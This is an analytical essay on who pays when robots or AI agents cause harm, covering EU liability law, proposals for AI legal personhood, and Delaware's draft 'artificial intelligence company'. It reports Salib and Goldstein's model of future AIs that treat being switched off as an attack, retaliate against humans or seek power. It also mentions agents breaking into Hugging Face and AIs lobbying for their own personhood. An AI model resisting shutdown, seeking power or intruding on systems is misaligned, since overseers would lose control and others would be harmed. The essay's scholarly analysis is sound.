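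The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 regime unless somebody substantially modifies them, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states had until the same date to change their national law. Hungary adopted its legislation in December 2025, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes the 27 countries as being at "markedly different stages".

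The pedestrian in the example would therefore have a better chance against the manufacturer of a new robot, though she would still have to prove a defect or have the court presume one. In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who had to prove that somebody was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Members of the European Parliament argued over that decision in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Socialists and Greens wanted liability rules for AI companies, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Part of the dispute concerns harm done while a company is still testing a system, which Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for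 Advanced AI?*. Rules for products on the market don't fit such harm well. So some of Danaher's gaps remain, but none of the politicians Stanciuc quotes suggests that the AI itself should pay.

Diamantis later came close to Danaher's view of the problem. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he warned that companies could escape liability by handing decisions from employees to algorithms, because the law defines corporate wrongdoing largely through what employees do and think. Companies can do this even if the law doesn't recognize electronic persons. Diamantis proposed that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

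In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he also suggested that a company with substantial control over an algorithm and substantial benefits from it should be liable for harm the algorithm does, as it would be for harm an employee does. A delivery company would be liable for its robot much as it is for a human courier. The algorithm would count as an employee only for the purpose of making the company liable, so it would need no legal personality or money of its own. This rule would deal with many liability shields, but it would not cover a robot that no company controls or profits from.

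Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concede that "very careful planning" might produce ways to hold robots, even that one, to their legal duties. They say a robot's violations of human rights would not necessarily be a problem if people had a workable way to sue it and it could pay or answer in some other way, but that it is unclear how to arrange either. The only funding they consider, though, is money in the robot's own account. They mention insurance only for floods and fires, although the Parliament had suggested it for robots too. An insurer could go on paying victims after the robot's account was empty.

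## Could an AI legal person be made answerable after all?

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant allowed that very careful planning might one day make a robot answerable for harm, and other writers have since tried some of that planning. The most detailed attempt is *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mainly researchers at Google DeepMind. They agree with the 2017 paper that legal personality is a bundle that lawmakers can divide, but they would use it to create accountability where there would otherwise be none. They cite papers that Bryson wrote alone in 2010 and 2018, and their paper is more a different answer to the same problem than a reply to the 2017 paper.

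### Suing an AI that nobody owns

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms somebody. They compare it to a ship, which can do enormous damage while its owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies. Maritime courts can therefore arrest the ship and hear the claim against it directly. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and give the money to the claimant. Similarly, a court could treat an ownerless AI as the defendant, seize its money and "arrest" its software.

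The obvious alternative is to require every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues think this would often fail. A sponsor could argue that she neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did. She might die or hide behind anonymous companies, and a system assembled from open-source code may never have had a sponsor. Strict liability for operators, which the EU's expert group recommended, would address the argument about control and foresight. Death is less of a problem, because a dead person's property normally passes to heirs or to the state. Hidden ownership is harder to solve, since a rule that the owner must pay is of little use to a victim who cannot identify the owner.

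The comparison with ships supports less than Leibo and colleagues want, though. An arrested ship owns nothing and has no rights against anyone. It is valuable property that a court can sell. The comparison is a good argument for letting courts seize AI systems and the accounts they control, but a legislature could allow that without making the AI a person. A ship is also valuable partly because nobody can copy it, and a buyer would pay little for seized software that other people already had.

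Leibo and colleagues borrow from Roman law a way to fund an AI agent's liabilities. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to the amount in the fund. Their "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance that an AI agent might have to hold before it could trade. The precedent is awkward because the Roman cap was itself a liability shield. Leibo and colleagues leave open whether an AI owner's liability would be capped in the same way.

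They would also have registrars issue certificates that an AI agent needs to operate in the economy, and a court could revoke them. The companies that supply the underlying language models would help with enforcement by refusing to serve agents that lacked valid credentials or were under sanctions.

But a banned agent could copy itself and apply for a new certificate. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which lets the people behind a failed business carry on without its debts. They suggest two ways to prevent it. Registrars could give each agent a permanent identity, require it to put up money that it would forfeit for bad behaviour, and check whether new applicants are banned agents in disguise. Or they could let an agent trade only if others supervised it and vouched for it. The supervisors would share the penalties if the agent caused harm. A copy would inherit the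 reputation of the agent that created it, so a banned agent would struggle to find anyone to vouch for its copies.

This might work well for agents whose owners want to do legitimate business. It is much less convincing for the ownerless or hidden agents that are supposed to make personhood necessary. Those agents are the least likely to register, and an agent running on a downloaded open-weight model does not need a model supplier's permission.

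### Giving an AI something to lose

An AI can pay damages only if it can own property. If a delivery robot cannot, the €50,000 in "its" account belongs to someone else, probably the operator. If the operator goes bankrupt, its other creditors may take the money before an injured pedestrian can. Those creditors could not take it if the robot owned it. The robot would also need to make contracts to earn more, so a duty to pay damages soon leads to rights as well. But keeping the robot's money separate also protects the operator, because the pedestrian cannot claim the operator's money if only the robot is liable.

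Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AI systems to own property for a different reason, which is that a court could then threaten to take it away. They are writing about future human-level AI with goals nobody intended, and are not replying to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. Under present law such a system would be a company's property, and the company would want to switch it off or reprogram it. The system would already expect this, so a court's threat of penalties would add nothing.

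They model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including switching an AI off.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side doesn't attack, attacking yields 5,000 rather than 3,000. If the other side does attack, it yields 1,000 rather than nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

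Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off would not reliably solve this, partly because humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable. They propose rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. An AI could then, for example, trade a cancer cure for computing power. Because both sides gain from each bargain, many years of trade could be worth more than winning a fight. An AI with property and customers would also have something to lose. A court could fine it or bar it from certain business, as a lawyer can lose her licence, and could make the penalty fit the offence.

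The payoffs are assumptions, as Salib and Goldstein say, and different ones would change some of their conclusions. Even with trade, their model has a second outcome in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. An AI might also use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer feared penalties. Salib and Goldstein would reduce this risk by forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight.

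The argument offers only indirect help to someone injured by a robot. Salib and Goldstein would set the penalties for those power-seeking offences by how far the breach helped the AI towards becoming ungovernable, since it may not have harmed anyone yet. Such penalties could deter an AI from seizing power, but deterrence is a different task from paying an injured pedestrian's hospital bill.

### Bryson's answer

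In 2018 someone who had seen the paper emailed Bryson to ask how the law could keep synthetic persons accountable if lawmakers created them. In a reply she published on her blog, she said the paper's point was that there is no way to ensure this. She thinks the law keeps order mainly by making the penalties for wrongdoing clear, and that no penalty a court can impose would matter to an AI system. A programmer could easily write a program that outputs "Don't put me in jail!", but nobody could program into it the human aversion to losing social status and years of a short life. She argues that even companies obey the law only to the extent that the people who control them suffer when the company does wrong.

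Bryson concludes that whoever chooses to let a system run autonomously must be the one who pays the fine or goes to prison. She thinks this is quite easy to arrange. Developers would have to document how they built and trained the system, and keep that documentation secure and encrypted. The system would log what it perceived and what it decided. A court could use these records, as it uses a company's accounts, as evidence of what the responsible human did.

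Bryson's "no way" is stronger than her paper with Diamantis and Grant, which left room for a solution. Another objection is that a penalty can influence an AI without frightening it. If a system needs money or computing power to reach its long-term goals, losing either hinders it, whether or not it feels anything. Salib and Goldstein have this kind of system in mind. Chesterman's similar point about fines also looks too narrow, because money is useful for most goals, not only financial gain.

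Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's argument is stronger for a machine that has no lasting goals of its own. Emptying a delivery robot's account by court order will not make the robot drive more carefully. Somebody has to retrain it or take it off the road, and the penalty needs to reach that person.

Bryson's position has since hardened. Her blog post of May 2026, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, replies to a correspondent working on a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. She writes that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that giving any artefact legal personhood would therefore "break justice and democracy". If anything that people can manufacture and copy quickly were given responsibility, she argues, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". She recommends the 2017 paper as one of three fuller statements of her view.

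Taken literally, this rules out too much. A company is also an artefact that people can create quickly and in large numbers, and the 2017 paper accepted companies as legal persons. Bryson adds that corporations are not people either, but that does not explain why the law should tolerate one kind of artificial person and not the other. She gives a better explanation in her 2018 reply, where she says that a penalty against a company can hurt the people in charge of it.

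### Twenty robots in twenty companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank states the worry about quick copying more exactly in a paper whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. The abstract does not mention Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, but Zucca starts from their question of who bears the cost when an AI entity causes harm.

Zucca first argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a company runs twenty delivery robots and sets aside €1,000,000 for accidents. It can put the robots and the money into one legal person, or make each robot a separate legal person with €50,000. Assume nobody else is liable and there is no insurance.

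| What happens | One entity with €1,000,000 | Twenty entities with €50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One robot causes €1,000,000 of harm | The victim collects €1,000,000 | The victim collects €50,000 |
| Each of the twenty robots causes €1,000,000 of harm | Each victim collects €50,000 | Each victim collects €50,000 |

After a single accident, the split saves the company €950,000 at the victim's expense, although the company has set aside as much money as before. Requiring every entity to hold some minimum capital does little to stop this, because the company can meet the requirement by putting a small sum in each of the twenty entities. One of Zucca's remedies is to add up liability across all the entities that one owner controls. The victim could then claim on the whole €1,000,000.

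Adding up liability does not help the twenty victims in the second row. Twenty accidents at once would be very unlikely if the robots failed independently, but they may all run on the same AI model, so one defect could affect them all. Insurance relies on most customers not claiming at the same time. The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a defect, yet according to Zucca, developers currently pay for only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in their models. Zucca would make them liable for that harm and require them to hold enough capital to pay for it.

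The usual capital rules might not be enough. European insurers, for instance, must hold enough capital to survive a year's losses with a probability of 99.5%, so the requirement doesn't cover losses expected less than once in 200 years. A company could meet such a rule and still gain almost nothing by preventing a rare failure that hit all its robots at once.

Zucca concludes that, under these conditions, limited liability for AI entities can be compatible with proper care, and so does not argue for a ban. But the conditions return much of the liability to owners and developers, as Bryson wanted.

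### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Legislators in Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, may soon have to vote on a version of the idea. In a July 2026 commentary for Fortune, the state's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, described a proposed "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. They argue, much as Leibo and colleagues do, that a legal identity for autonomous systems would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it.

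The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), sets out the terms. The legal person would be the company, and an AI agent would manage it. The company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would have exactly one owner, called the member. The bill's general definition of a member includes human beings, but only organisations formed in Delaware could apply to the trial it sets up. If the company lost its member, it would have to wind up its business, so Delaware would not be creating ownerless AI. If the company lost its AI agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days.

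Only the AIC would be liable for its debts. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that this liability shield was the incentive for companies to take part. The member would still be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. If the AIC was short of capital when it caused the harm, a victim could also seek to hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely its instrument.

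An AIC would count as adequately capitalised only if it had enough capital for its line of business. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set, and it would need at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The member would have to provide the money at the start and top it up when necessary, and the AIC's creditors could enforce this duty. The member could not take out profits if that left the AIC short. Insurance would be optional.

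It is unclear how much the duty to top up requires a member to pay. Suppose an AIC with $50,000 injures a pedestrian and a court awards her $1,000,000. The member must keep the AIC adequately capitalised, which on a literal reading means paying in enough to cover the whole award. But under another section, a member is not liable for an AIC's debts, even "by way of contribution", merely because it is the member. The literal reading leaves the member with hardly any protection, but if the other section limits the duty, the pedestrian may be $950,000 short. The drafters evidently want to protect members from liability, but they should specify which reading they intend before anyone votes on the draft.

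Several of the problems described in the 2017 paper are much less serious under these terms. Victims would know how to sue, because every AIC would need a registered agent in Delaware to accept court papers. Every AIC would also always have a member with duties. The AI agent would have to document its actions, and the member would have to keep relevant records for at least two years after the trial. Courts would presume that an AIC knows whatever its AI agent can work out, and that the agent intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. This is close to what Diamantis proposed in 2020 for ordinary companies.

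An AIC could still be an empty legal person, because its member could itself be a limited liability company, whose duty to top up the AIC would be worth only as much as the company had. Requiring applicants to prove that they were adequately capitalised helps, but a company can lose its money later. The Delaware General Assembly's draft does not stop one company from owning several AICs, although it would need a separate approval for each innovation it wanted to test, and no rule adds their assets together. An AIC would have to tell its business partners about the shield before dealing with them, but a pedestrian would get no warning and could do little with one.

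Delaware also has an interest in making the new form popular. Taxes and fees from companies make up about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Participants could also ask for exemptions from state regulations, which the relevant agency would have to approve. When asked whether an AIC might run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", then added that he did not believe a company would do that in the real world.

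On 19 November 2026 the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature, as Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. She also points out that many of the records companies gave to regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Legislators expect to take the bill up in 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

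### States that have ruled it out

Some other states have instead banned AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. At least four states now have such bans, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). These laws prevent a legislature or court from drifting into recognising an electronic person, but they don't settle who pays when an AI system hurts somebody. They also might not affect an AIC, because the legal person is the company, not the AI that manages it.

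Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, think such distinctions offer little protection. They say that Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. That describes the draft loosely, since the AIC would own the property and the member could retrain the agent or dissolve the company. Their description would be more accurate if members left everything to their agents, and being able to do so is what makes the scheme attractive.

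Hoel and Aguirre argue that present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would not be the kind that makes a person. Their practical recommendations resemble Bryson's. They want people to control AI systems, and they want those systems registered and their decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. Leibo and colleagues also rely on registration, but they would use it to make the AI itself answerable.

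The two authors go further than the 2017 paper, claiming that almost any right for AI would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that leaves humans without power. One right need not lead to others, since companies have owned property for centuries without gaining the right to marry or stand for office. But AI could be different. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, expects some of the pressure for legal personhood to come from AI systems themselves. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy political influence, but a chatbot can argue for personhood to its users without spending money.
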